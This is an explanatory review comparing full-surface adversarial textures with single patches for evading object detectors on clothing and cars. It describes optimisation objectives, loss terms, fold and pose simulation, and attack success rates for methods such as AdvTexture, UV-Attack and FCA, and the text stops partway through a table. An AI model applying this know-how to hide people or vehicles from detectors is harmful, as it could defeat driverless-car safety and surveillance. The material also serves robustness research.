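# Full-surface adversarial textures against object detectors, compared with single patches

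## What is a full-surface adversarial texture, and how does it differ from a patch?

An object detector is a program, in practice a neural network, that takes a camera image and returns a labelled rectangle around each person, car or other object it finds. Surveillance cameras, drones and driverless cars all rely on detectors. An adversarial texture is a colour pattern that an attacker computes so that the detector misses or mislabels the object it is on. Early versions covered one small region, as a sticker or a sheet of card, and are called adversarial patches. A full-surface texture covers every paintable part of the object, such as the whole bodywork of a car or a full set of clothes. Whether covering more of an object hides it better, as one would expect, has to be tested, and the results are hard to compare because papers differ both in which surfaces they cover and in how they count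 a missed object.

### What a detector outputs

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked the detector YOLOv2. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser and makes five predictions in every cell, so an image 640 pixels square yields 20 × 20 cells and 2,000 predictions. Each prediction consists of a box (position, width and height), an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object), and a class score for every category the network can detect.

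Nearly all of these candidates are useless, so the detector filters them. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software multiplies objectness by class score to get a confidence, discards every box below a fixed threshold, and then removes duplicates among boxes that overlap heavily. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them, but they also score boxes and apply a cut-off.

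Hiding is possible because the detector drops boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose a box around a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.8 and a "person" score of 0.9. Its confidence is their product, 0.72, so with a threshold of 0.4 the system reports a person. If a pattern lowers the objectness to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the confidence falls to 0.36 and the box is dropped. The network still computes the box in the right place, but it doesn't appear in the output that later stages receive.

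How well a patch works depends a good deal on which detector score it is optimised to lower. Thys and colleagues optimised patches against the objectness score, the class score, and the product of the two, then measured recall (the share of reference boxes the detector still reported) at a threshold of 0.4. Recall fell from 100% to 26.46% for objectness, 39.31% for the product and 77.58% for the class score. Patches optimised against the class score, alone or in the product, tended to resemble another category; one looked like a teddy bear to both the detector and people. Recall without a patch is 100% by construction, because the reference boxes came from the same detector. A patch of random noise cut recall to 87.14%, so some of the loss comes from putting any busy square on a person.

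### From faint noise to printed patches to whole surfaces

The first adversarial examples were digital. An attacker changed pixels throughout an image by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network gave a wrong answer. This method is of little use to someone standing in front of a camera, who controls an object but can't edit the image's pixels directly.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of the image with a conspicuous pattern instead of trying to make the change invisible. They optimised the pattern over many images, positions, rotations and sizes so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. They attacked a classifier, a network that assigns one label to a whole image. It labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence when a printed sticker of the pattern was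 beside the banana. Brown and colleagues' explanation was that a classifier has to pick the one most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent than any real object.

That explanation also implies that attacking a detector is a different problem, since a detector reports many objects at once. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to find a toaster where the sticker was and detect everything else as usual. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) confirms that patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors, where the attacker has to suppress many proposed boxes. It then describes DPatch, which attacked detectors only in digital images, and work by Lee and Kolter that extended the attack to real scenes. Shortly before Lee and Kolter's paper, Thys and colleagues had attacked the detection of people, who vary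 far more in appearance than the stop signs used in earlier experiments. Their patch was a card about 40 cm square, held in front of the body and facing the camera.

Some months before the toaster sticker, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a computed texture over its entire surface. In 100 photographs from many angles, a classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times, and a turtle twice. The texture only subtly altered an ordinary turtle's colouring, and the attack did not target a detector. Thys and colleagues mention an attack on a detector that filled the whole red area of a stop sign, which is a kind of full coverage, but on a flat object.

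Later work combined a detector as the target, a large curved or flexible object, and a pattern that didn't need to be faint. An early example for vehicles is *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), short for Full-coverage Camouflage Attack. For clothing, *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) introduced a method called AdvTexture. Both papers were motivated by the segment-missing problem, in which a patch stops working once the camera moves and part of the patch drops out of view.

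### Four designs

Wang and colleagues illustrate the options on one car, and their picture makes a serviceable classification.

- A *single patch* is one computed pattern in one place, such as a panel standing in front of the car.
- *Partial coverage* puts a computed pattern on some panels only. In the example that Wang and colleagues criticise, these are the roof, hood and doors.
- A *tiled pattern* is one small computed pattern, repeated until it covers the body.
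- A *texture optimised over the whole surface* has no repeating unit. Every point of the bodywork gets its own colour, and the attacker adjusts all of them together.

"Whole" needs a small qualification: Wang and colleagues leave the glass, tyres and lights bare.

A tiled patch and a jointly optimised texture can cover the same area. They differ in how much the optimiser can vary, which is why Wang and colleagues describe tiling as "essentially" the optimisation of a patch. Comparing a single patch with a tiled version of it therefore tests the effect of coverage, while comparing a tiled pattern with a jointly optimised texture tests the effect of giving the optimiser more freedom. Many comparisons change both coverage and freedom at once.

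The boundary between a tiled patch and a full-surface texture is not always sharp. AdvTexture produces cloth with a repeating structure, but any local part of the cloth must be adversarial by itself, which isn't necessarily true of a patch copied side by side. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds clothing patterns from an arrangement of learnable tiles, somewhere between repetition and a free texture. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tiled older patches over the clothes "for fairness" when comparing them with the texture from *VFACamou*, their method for clothing seen from drones. The row in their results named after a well-known patch therefore describes a tiled pattern and shows little about how the original patch would perform.

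The term "camouflage" does not distinguish between these designs, because papers apply it to most of them. Brown and colleagues' camouflaged patches are stickers made to resemble an innocent picture, such as a tie-dye pattern. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes Universal Physical Camouflage, a method that trains several separate patches. Wang and colleagues count anything painted onto the object itself, including tiled patterns. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) requires that a camouflage attack also escape the notice of human observers. The word can thus refer to how much of the surface a pattern covers or to how little it stands out. These properties are independent, since a texture can cover an entire car and still be garish.

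### The shared objective

Underneath, most of these attacks solve the same problem. In words: choose the pattern that makes the detector's score for the object as low as possible, on average, over the views, distances and lighting conditions in which a camera might catch it. As a formula:

$$T^{*}=\arg\min_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{v,d,\ell}\Big[\,s\big(F(R(T;\,v,d,\ell))\big)\Big]$$

Here *T* is the texture, and *R* produces an image of the textured object from viewpoint *v*, at distance *d*, under lighting *ℓ*. *F* is the detector, *s* picks out the score the attacker wants to lower, and 𝔼 is the average over random draws of *v*, *d* and *ℓ*.

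Athalye and colleagues introduced this averaging under the name Expectation over Transformation. Their version maximised the probability of a chosen wrong class and added a penalty for visible change, but the structure is the same. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. It draws a few random conditions, makes the images, and runs the detector, which stays fixed throughout. It then works out how each colour in the texture affected the score, shifts the colours slightly to improve the attack, and repeats with new conditions.

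For a flat patch, *R* can simply paste a rotated, rescaled square into a photograph. For a whole car, *R* needs a differentiable renderer, which is software that draws a 3D object and lets an attacker trace the detector's error back to the texture's colours. It often also needs an object mask, an image that marks which pixels belong to the car.

The range of conditions included in the average is a good indication of what a pattern is for. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees each way and varied its size, brightness and contrast. Yan and colleagues drew camera directions from the full circle around the person. Athalye and colleagues observed that a broader set of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object, which gives some reason to expect that an all-round effect needs more pattern than a frontal one. Even when the average is low, the attack may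 do nothing from some views, and a single summary figure will not show these failures.

The choice of *s* varies too. Thys and colleagues minimised the highest objectness score in the image, with extra terms that favour printable colours and smooth transitions. Wang and colleagues combined objectness and class score with the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Two full-surface textures may therefore differ in strength because of their loss functions rather than their coverage.

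An attacker needs access to the detector's internals to trace the score back to the colours. A detector used in this way to compute the texture is called a white-box detector, and any other detector is a black-box detector. Transfer means that the effect carries over from a white-box detector to a black-box one. Brown and colleagues tested for it by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. Wang and colleagues computed their car texture on YOLOv3 and evaluated it on YOLOv5, SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. Thys and colleagues acknowledged that their patches did not transfer well from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN.

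### How papers count a missed object

Every metric in this field needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual rule sets a threshold on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box that covers exactly the upper 40% of a person's true box has an IoU of 0.4, so it counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.3 but a miss at 0.5.

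*P@0.5* is the share of test images in which the detector correctly finds the target at an IoU threshold of 0.5. *AP@0.5*, average precision, uses the same IoU threshold but covers all confidence thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) against recall as the confidence threshold is lowered. *mAP* usually means the average of AP over classes. For all of these, a lower value means a stronger attack. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of detections lost, so a higher value means a stronger attack.

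In 100 images with one car each, a detector might detect 90 cars before the attack and only 27 of those 90 after it. The attack removes 63 of the 90 detections, so the ASR is 70%. If the detector still misses the other 10 cars, P@0.5 on the same images falls from 90% to 27%.

If the ASR is calculated over all 100 cars instead of the 90 detected in the clean images, it becomes 73%. Under that rule, the detector would show an ASR of 10% with no attack at all. Both conventions are in use, at least approximately. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) counts only objects that the detector found in the clean images. Yan and colleagues define ASR as the proportion of instances in which the detector fails to find the person, which, read literally, includes people it would have missed anyway. *Attack Anything* (2024) uses ASR to mean the relative drop in mAP or in the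 detection rate. Definitions of mAP also differ, as *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) notes. The survey itself reserves the term for an average over several IoU thresholds.

The denominator is a minor nuisance next to the IoU threshold. Yan and colleagues tested AdvTexture on Faster R-CNN at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5 and changed only the overlap they required:

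| IoU needed to count as detected | ASR of AdvTexture |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.12% |
| 0.1 | 12.08% |
| 0.3 | 37.22% |
| 0.5 | 62.20% |

The same texture on the same detector is either nearly harmless or fairly strong. The likely explanation is that the detector still put boxes on most of these people, only badly placed ones. (A few other rows in the same comparison fall slightly as the threshold rises, which a fixed set of detections could not produce, so the numbers seem to carry a point or two of sampling noise. That is nowhere near enough to explain a gap of 54 points.)

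Cao and colleagues argue that AP and ASR at a threshold of 0.5 overstate the danger. A patch may break one good box into several poor ones, or leave a single box around the upper body. Both measures count these as successes, yet a driverless car would presumably still brake for a pedestrian detected at half size. They propose a stricter measure, PASR, which counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true one. For an existing patch computed on YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv3, ASR was 52.28% and PASR 36.16%. But PASR is lenient in another way, because it counts an image as a success if any one person in it vanishes. In some of their tests it exceeds ASR, as with a patch computed on YOLOv3 and tested on YOLOv4, where PASR was 35.34% and ASR 30.32%.

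Readers also cannot convert one metric into another. Wang and colleagues report that their texture cut P@0.5 on YOLOv5 from 92.07% to 32.07%, a relative loss of about 65%, while their ASR for the same detector is 87.67%. On Faster R-CNN, the relative loss is about 60% and the ASR is 72.11%, so no constant correction works. Two papers could therefore report numbers this far apart for the same texture. The reliable comparisons are those in which one team tested both designs on the same images, with the same detector and thresholds.

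## Why does one patch fail when the camera moves, and how is clothing covered instead?

When an attacker computes a patch, the optimiser adjusts all its colours together, on images in which the whole patch faces the camera. This doesn't train half of the patch to work without the other half. When the wearer turns, the cloth bends and part of the pattern goes out of view, so the camera may capture only a strip. On a roughly cylindrical torso, a patch that spans a quarter of the circumference starts to disappear after a turn of 45 degrees, and half of it is gone after 90 degrees. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, which introduced AdvTexture, calls this the segment-missing problem.

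In *3D Invisible Cloak*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) tested how much of a patch can be covered before it stops working. They printed a 29 × 43 cm patch on clothing and covered random parts of it with black stickers of increasing size. YOLOv2 still failed to detect the wearer with 20% of the patch covered, but the attack failed at 22% or more. They attribute the failure to all parts of the pattern acting together, so that what remains is too weak by itself. The limit depends on how the attacker computed the patch. Another of their patches, optimised with random regions blanked out, still worked in photographs where a hand or a notebook hid a larger part of it.

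Copying the patch all over a garment keeps some of the pattern in view from every side. But the camera may then capture, for example, the right half of one copy and the left half of the next, a combination that the optimisation did not include.

### What a random piece of a patch is worth

The AdvTexture team measured this loss of effect digitally. They pasted the whole patch by Thys and colleagues onto the people in 288 test photographs, and YOLOv2's AP fell from 1.000, again the starting value by construction, to 0.352. When they instead tiled the patch and pasted pieces cut from random positions in the tiling, AP fell only to 0.827, so almost three quarters of the original drop was gone. The pieces still had some effect, since a pattern of random colours gave 0.963. Random pieces of AdvTexture gave 0.362.

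| Pattern | Pasted piece | AP of YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | random crop | 0.963 |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | whole patch | 0.352 |
| The same patch, tiled | random crop | 0.827 |
| Large patch, twice the crop's side length | random crop | 0.606 |
| Large patch, six times the crop's side length | random crop | 0.855 |
| Repeating tile, optimised without a generator | random crop | 0.664 |
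| Generator alone (AdvTexture's first stage) | random crop | 0.470 |
| AdvTexture (both stages) | random crop | 0.362 |

The intact patch, seen head-on, still hides a person slightly better than AdvTexture. On this evidence, the texture's advantage is that it works about equally well wherever the crop falls. In a second test, the patch weakened as the cropping window moved away from the patch's original position. Tiling the patch slowed this decline but didn't stop it, while AdvTexture's effectiveness stayed roughly level.

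### How TC-EGA makes every region adversarial

The method behind AdvTexture is called TC-EGA, for Toroidal-Cropping-based Expandable Generative Attack, and it has two stages.

The first stage trains a generator, a neural network that turns a grid of random numbers into a pattern. Every layer is a convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position, and the random numbers come from the same distribution everywhere on the grid. Although the pattern varies from place to place, any two regions of equal size therefore follow the same probability distribution, apart from effects at the outer edge. This means the generator can be trained to produce patterns about the size of one patch, until they typically fool the detector. Feeding it a larger grid then produces a larger cloth, and every patch-sized region of that cloth should be about as adversarial as the training patches.

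The training objective has two parts. The team gives each patch an energy *U*, which combines the detector's average confidence with a penalty for abrupt colour changes, and asks the generator to produce low-energy patches more often than high-energy ones. Written out, with *G* for the generator and *z* for its random input, this becomes

$$\min_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[U(G(z))\big]-I\big(G(z);z\big)$$

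The first term lowers the detector's confidence. In the second, *I* is mutual information, which measures how strongly the patch depends on the input. This term keeps the generator from producing the same patch for every input. Before pasting each patch onto a person, the software varies its size, contrast and brightness and warps it with a thin plate spline, a smooth distortion like stretching a rubber sheet by pulling it at a few points. This warp imitates creases in the cloth, and most later clothing methods use it too.

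A texture drawn at random from the trained generator already lowers AP to 0.470. In the second stage, the team freezes the generator and searches for a better input. An input large enough for a whole length of cloth would be hard to optimise, so they optimise a small unit of 4 × 4 cells and repeat it. They treat the unit's opposite edges as joined, as on a torus (a ring doughnut), so a window that runs off the right edge continues from the left, and one that runs off the top continues from the bottom. At each step, they cut a 9 × 9 window at a random offset, generate a patch from it, and adjust the unit to lower the detector's confidence.

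These windows constantly cross the joins between neighbouring units, so the search improves the joins along with the rest of the pattern, which does not happen when an ordinary patch is tiled.

### Why a bigger patch did worse

A simpler method skips the generator and optimises one large patch directly, cutting a random 150-pixel square from it at each step. A patch measuring 300 pixels a side lowered the detector's AP to 0.606. One measuring 900 pixels a side lowered it only to 0.855, slightly worse than random pieces of the old tiled patch, even though the optimiser had far more colours to work with.

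The AdvTexture paper's only explanation is that large patches are difficult to optimise. This may be because the square used in each training step covers a quarter of the smaller patch but only one thirty-sixth of the larger one, so each part of the larger patch receives about a ninth as many adjustments over the same number of steps. Improving one corner also does not improve the others, whereas every training step of a convolutional generator changes filters that act on the whole cloth.

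An optimiser that controls more surface can in practice do much worse than one that controls less, even though in principle it could always reproduce the smaller solution. A poor result from a large texture, on clothing or any other object, may therefore be due to the optimiser's search rather than the amount of surface covered.

### The garments on real people

For the physical tests, three people wore the clothes and turned slowly on the spot, 2 m from a fixed camera, once indoors and once outdoors. The team took 32 frames from each of the six videos, or 192 per garment. A frame counted as a success if no "person" box above the confidence threshold overlapped the true box with an IoU above 0.5. The team calculated ASR at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results.

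Single patches worked from the front but became less effective as the wearer turned. Tiled patches had some effect from all sides and did better than single patches over the full turn, but their mean ASR stayed below 0.5 at almost every angle. AdvTexture came close to 1.0 from directly in front and directly behind, but was weaker from the side, where less cloth is visible.

Against YOLOv2, the mean ASR was 0.893 for a dress, 0.771 for a T-shirt and 0.287 for a skirt, compared with 0.092 for clothing in random colours. The AdvTexture paper attributes the differences between garments to the area of texture that the camera captures. That may well be right, but the garments also differ in shape and in position on the body. A skirt leaves the chest, shoulders and arms uncovered, and if those parts most help a detector recognise a person, a skirt would do badly at any size. The comparison may also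 rest on only the indoor half of the footage, because the T-shirt's 0.771 is identical to the figure the study gives elsewhere for indoor frames alone, while indoor and outdoor frames together give 0.743.

The T-shirt's mean ASR fell sharply with distance, from 0.791 at 1.6 m to 0.257 at 7 m, which is still close range for a surveillance camera. Textures computed for other detectors also worked when worn, with ASRs of 0.930 on Faster R-CNN, 0.855 on Mask R-CNN and 0.701 on YOLOv3. For YOLOv3, however, the team first shrank the video frames by half, which a wearer could not do. YOLOv3 has separate branches for large, medium and small objects. The training had mostly attacked the medium branch, and the people in the full-size frames were too large for it.

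A more serious reservation is that AdvTexture's ASR depends heavily on the IoU threshold. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on AdvTexture, retested it on rendered images with Faster R-CNN in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*. Its ASR was 99.98% at a threshold of 0.5, but 21.73% at 0.1 and 1.44% at 0.01. This fall is even steeper than the one Yan and colleagues measured, and again suggests that the detector put boxes in the wrong place rather than drawing none. In the same retest, the ASR of the tiled patch by Thys and colleagues dropped only from 85.97% to 69.33%, so the older patch beats AdvTexture at low thresholds. AdvTexture's results with worn clothing all use the 0.5 threshold, so they probably overstate how often a wearer goes wholly undetected.

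### Simulating folds

AdvTexture needs no 3D model of the wearer. Its designers rejected one because they judged that rendering software could not reproduce how cloth deforms. Other teams included the deformation in the optimisation.

Xue and colleagues did so without modelling a body. They trained a single flat patch, using software to imitate the effects of wearing it. At each training step, the software adds shading for the curve of the torso and for wrinkles, tilts the patch, and blanks out random regions. In photographs taken from 3 m away and 15 degrees off-centre, a patch optimised without any of these effects already had an ASR of 87% on YOLOv2. Adding them one at a time raised this to between 92.5% and 97%, and all four together gave 97.5%. At 4 m, the patch trained with all four averaged 69% outdoors and 61% indoors.

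The abstract of *3D Invisible Cloak* also reports 77% on video of moving people, but for the version optimised without the simulated folds and tilts. The figure is therefore not evidence that simulating them helps when someone walks about.

AdvCaT, a method by Hu and colleagues that later papers call AdvCamou, uses 3D meshes of a person, a T-shirt and trousers. It builds the pattern from a Voronoi diagram so that the result can pass for ordinary camouflage fabric. The diagram starts with a set of points and assigns each place on the surface to the nearest one. The optimiser mainly moves these points, which changes the shapes of the blotches, while the palette stays small.

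Seams make folds hard to model on a mesh. A real T-shirt is made from flat pieces of fabric, and the UV map, which links each point on the 3D garment to a point in a flat image, follows those pieces so that each can be printed at the right size. Points on opposite sides of a seam touch on the body but may be far apart in the flat image. If the software shifts the flat image to imitate cloth sliding over the body, colours from the back appear on the sleeves and blank background appears on the chest.

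Hu and colleagues therefore keep a second flat map with the seams pulled together, so that neighbouring points on the garment are also neighbours on the map. For each pixel of the rendered image, the software finds the matching point on the second map, shifts it with a thin plate spline, finds the corresponding point on the printable map, and reads the colour there. A separate step distorts the 3D mesh.

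The worn test isolates the effect of the fold simulation unusually well because the clothes compared had the same coverage and style. Clothes whose pattern Hu and colleagues optimised with the simulation had an ASR of 85.94% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 19.27% for the same kind of pattern optimised without it and 0% for random camouflage. They also used an IoU threshold of 0.1, which is much harder on the attack than AdvTexture's 0.5. However, they tested only three people of nearly equal height (175 to 178 cm), and the reported success rate, above 61.5%, holds for distances under 4 m.

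### Simulating a moving body

A distorted mesh still has only one pose. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) uses a dynamic neural radiance field, a network trained on video of a person that can then render that person in other poses and from other directions. Such networks usually output a colour for each pixel, so the clothing's texture is stored in the network's weights. The network in *UV-Attack* instead outputs which body part the pixel belongs to and where it lies on that part's flat texture image, and the software looks up the colour there. An attacker can therefore change the texture without retraining the network, and can trace the detector's error back to the texture.

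Li and colleagues sample the poses from a probability distribution that they fitted to video of the target and to a public collection of human poses. Each round of training draws 100 combinations of pose, camera position, lighting and background, so the attack now averages over pose as well as the conditions in the previous section's formula. The method handles folds more simply, by applying a thin plate spline to the texture image.

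UV-Attack covers the clothes with repeated copies of a patch. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces the patch, and the attack optimises the random noise from which the generator starts. Any advantage UV-Attack has over AdvCaT therefore doesn't come from giving each point of the surface its own colour.

The gain seems to come almost entirely from the training poses. Li and colleagues tested on 1,000 unseen poses, using Faster R-CNN and an IoU threshold of 0.5. The same image generator had an attack success rate of 25.50% when optimised on a fixed pose, 85.60% with poses taken from a video, and 92.75% with poses drawn from the fitted distribution. When they held the pose fixed in both training and testing, AdvCaT and UV-Attack performed almost equally, at 97.20% and 98.36% with an IoU threshold of 0.1.

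The 92.7% comes from rendered images, although the abstract describes it as a result in "dynamic video settings". In the main comparison using printed clothes on real people, success was 82% on Faster R-CNN. The paper's other tests range from 80% in a library to 98% outdoors in the early afternoon, at distances of 1 to 5 m where stated. Success fell by 20% to 35% when one person wore a pattern computed for another's body.

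Editing the texture part by part also gave Li and colleagues a cleaner test of garment size than a dress and a skirt could provide:

| Parts of the body covered | ASR on Faster R-CNN | ASR on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 23.26% | 41.16% |
| Upper body and arms | 47.38% | 64.67% |
| Upper body and thighs | 56.39% | 66.93% |
| Upper body, arms and thighs | 84.35% | 87.68% |

Covering each additional body part helps, and the gains are roughly additive. On Faster R-CNN, covering the arms adds 24 points, covering the thighs adds 33, and covering both adds 61. Position still changes along with area, so the table can't show how much a square centimetre on the arm contributes compared with one on the thigh. But it does make it harder to attribute the AdvTexture results to the cut of the garments alone.

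VFACamou keeps this kind of body renderer and adapts it to drones. It varies the camera's elevation between 2 and 18 degrees, shrinks the person to between 30% and 45% of the original height, and estimates the lighting from the background photograph so that the rendered figure matches. It also minimises the overlap between the true box and any confident "person" box, instead of minimising confidence. This targets the badly placed boxes that make AdvTexture look strong at an IoU threshold of 0.5. VFACamou's ASR on Faster R-CNN is therefore about 93% at every IoU threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. On YOLOv8 it is about 67%. Without the variation in size during training, the Faster R-CNN figure drops to 58.96%. These results are all digital. In the physical test, a drone filmed one person in a printed long-sleeved shirt and trousers, and the paper reports the results only as a chart.

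### The same textures under four tests

Each team retested earlier teams' textures, so the same texture can be compared under different conditions. All the figures below are ASR on rendered images, for textures computed on Faster R-CNN and tested on it at an IoU threshold of 0.1.

| Texture | Hu and colleagues: clothed mesh | Li and colleagues: fixed pose | Li and colleagues: new poses | Yan and colleagues: varied poses and sizes |
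|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 21.73% | 22.54% | 6.75% | 12.08% |
| AdvCaT | 99.21% | 97.20% | 25.50% | 3.64% |
| UV-Attack | – | 98.36% | 85.80% | 43.28% |
| VFACamou | – | – | – | 93.02% |

AdvCaT goes from near-perfect to near-useless even though it covers no less area. The simplest explanation is that a texture works under the conditions its designers averaged over when optimizing it, and fails outside them. The comparison between a fixed pose and new poses supports this, since a single team ran both tests.

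The last column is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues say they trained and tested the rival methods on varied poses, so an unfamiliar pose shouldn't explain AdvCaT's 3.64%. The cause may be the smaller figures, or the older method may have been poorly adapted to the new renderer. Every team's own method also comes first in its own test, so VFACamou's 93% will probably shrink when someone else measures it.

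### Patterns pasted on people and patterns worn by them

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) comes closest to comparing a patch with full clothing for one family of patterns. The design is more restricted than AdvCaT's. It has 256 points, each with a fixed colour from a camouflage palette, and the optimiser may only move them. That leaves 512 numbers to choose, whereas a free pattern of 256 × 256 pixels has almost 200,000. To make the diagram differentiable, each pixel takes a weighted mixture of all the colours, in which the weight of point *i* depends on its distance *dᵢ* from the pixel:

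$$w_i=\frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/\tau}}$$

With a very small τ, the nearest point supplies practically all of the colour and the cells have sharp edges.

The first experiment pasted the pattern as a square inside each person's box, in ordinary photographs, with YOLOv10 as the detector. The baseline was a Voronoi pattern in the same colours with randomly placed points, so the comparison leaves out whatever any busy square would do. Optimisation lowered AP by just 0.02 to 0.06. In the second experiment, masks marked the clothing in computer-generated images of people, and the pattern filled it. Now the drop was between 0.32 and 0.43. (AP here is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalises poorly fitted boxes more than AP@0.5 does.)

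Coverage alone may not explain the difference, because the second experiment also used synthetic images instead of real ones, supplied many more of them for training, and kept the pattern within the body's outline, where the pasted square could cut across it. Swapping the two sets of patterns helps to separate these factors. The patterns optimised as pasted squares lowered AP by only 0.06 to 0.08 when spread over the clothing of the synthetic people against new backgrounds. The patterns optimised for clothing lowered it by 0.35 to 0.51 on the same people and backgrounds. The covered area was identical, so covering the clothes did little unless the attacker had also optimised the pattern for clothing. The study suggests that the pasted squares' smaller and less varied training set may explain their weak transfer. This is plausible, and the experiment doesn't rule it out.

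There was no physical test, and the masks cut the pattern to the outline of the clothes without bending it around the body. Recolouring an optimised pattern with a different camouflage palette also removed nearly all of its effect.

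## How is a texture optimised over a whole vehicle?

Car bodywork doesn't crease, so the attacker doesn't have to account for folds and poses as they would with clothing. But it curves, shines and picks up shadows, and a camera may see it from any side. The optimiser therefore needs pictures of the car from many viewpoints, each showing the latest version of the texture. Most teams get these pictures from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator based on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. The engine draws a convincing car but doesn't supply gradients, which describe how much each pixel would change if one colour in the texture changed slightly. Without them, an attacker can measure how well a texture works but can't calculate how to improve it.

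### Tiled patterns computed without gradients

*CAMOU* (Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues, 2019) trains a second neural network, a clone of the simulator and detector together, to predict how the detector will score a car painted with a given pattern. The method alternates between training the clone and searching for a better pattern. In the training step, the simulator paints the car, the detector scores it, and the result is used to update the clone. In the search step, the attacker looks for the pattern with the lowest predicted score, which is easy because the clone, unlike the simulator, supplies gradients. The steps presumably alternate because the clone predicts well only for patterns like those it was trained on, and the search keeps producing new ones.

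Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, searched directly, without a clone, for a small mosaic of coloured blocks, then enlarged it and repeated it across the car. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, describe the search as a genetic algorithm, which scores a set of candidates, keeps the best, and mixes and alters them to produce the next set. Neither CAMOU nor this search needs access to the detector's internals.

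How much did these searches achieve? Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, rebuilt both methods for the same simulated car, with YOLOv3 as the target, and added two patterns that nobody had optimised. DTA, the same team's earlier method, does use gradients. (AP runs from 0 to 100 throughout this section.)

| Pattern covering the car | AP@0.5 on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 90.67 |
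| Random colours | 70.01 |
| Simple camouflage, not optimised | 60.26 |
| CAMOU | 59.20 |
| Wu and colleagues | 58.02 |
| DTA | 33.33 |

The two searches beat random colours by 11 or 12 points but barely beat simple camouflage. On SSD, a detector that none of the methods had targeted, simple camouflage was the strongest of the first five rows. DTA did far better than the searches, by about 25 points. All three methods repeated a mosaic of 16 × 16 blocks (768 numbers, counting red, green and blue separately) over the same car, so the gap can't come from coverage or a finer pattern. Gradients are the obvious explanation, but some caution is needed because the team that designed DTA also rebuilt the two older methods.

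### The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack, step by step

FCA (2021) uses a neural renderer instead of the game engine to render the car only. Earlier researchers had built this differentiable renderer for use with neural networks. Wang and colleagues start with 12,500 simulator images of a car, with the camera's position and direction known for each image. They also start with a 3D mesh, which represents the car's surface as small triangles, and a texture of random noise. They then optimise the texture in repeated rounds.

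1. The software picks a small batch of simulator images and looks up their camera positions.
2. The renderer draws the mesh from those positions, with the current texture on it.
3. The software pastes the drawn car over the original one in each image.
4. YOLOv3 processes the images and outputs its boxes and scores.
5. A loss function combines these into a single number, which is low when the detector has failed to find the car.
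6. The software calculates how each colour in the texture affected that number, and shifts the colours to reduce it.

The last step depends on the chain rule from calculus. With *L* for the loss, *T* for the texture and *Iₚ* for the colour of pixel *p*,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}=\sum_{p}\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_p}\,\frac{\partial I_p}{\partial T}$$

The first factor is how the loss changes with a pixel, which the attacker can compute for any detector whose weights they hold. The second is how the pixel changes with the texture, which can be computed with a differentiable renderer but not with a game engine. This second factor is fairly simple here because the car's shape and the camera stay fixed within a round. Each pixel on the bodywork is then a weighted mixture of a few texture colours, dimmed or brightened by the lighting, so changing one of those colours changes the pixel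 in proportion.

The gradient for each piece of texture is the sum of contributions from every pixel in which it appears. A door that fills half the frame in thousands of images gets strong and frequent corrections, whereas a strip of roof visible only from high cameras gets few. Training viewpoints therefore matter more for a free texture than for a repeated tile, because the tile's colours appear all over the car and receive corrections from every view.

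### What each loss term suppresses

FCA's loss has four terms:

$$L=0.05\,L_{\text{box}}+1.0\,L_{\text{obj}}+0.5\,L_{\text{class}}+1.0\,L_{\text{smooth}}$$

- *L_box* is the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. Lowering it pushes the box off the car or changes its size.
- *L_obj* is the objectness score. Lowering it makes the detector treat the region as empty.
- *L_class* is the score for "car". Lowering it makes the detector choose another label, or none with enough confidence.
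- *L_smooth* adds up the squared colour differences between neighbouring pixels of the rendered image. It suppresses speckle and does nothing to the detector.

Wang and colleagues ran the optimisation with different subsets of these terms. The results below are attack success rates on two detectors that the texture did not target. Every row except the fifth includes the smoothness term.

| Terms in the loss | ASR on YOLOv5 | ASR on Faster R-CNN |
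|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 46.16% | 49.69% |
| Class | 82.83% | 65.25% |
| Box overlap | 90.96% | 55.84% |
| Class and objectness | 84.49% | 68.16% |
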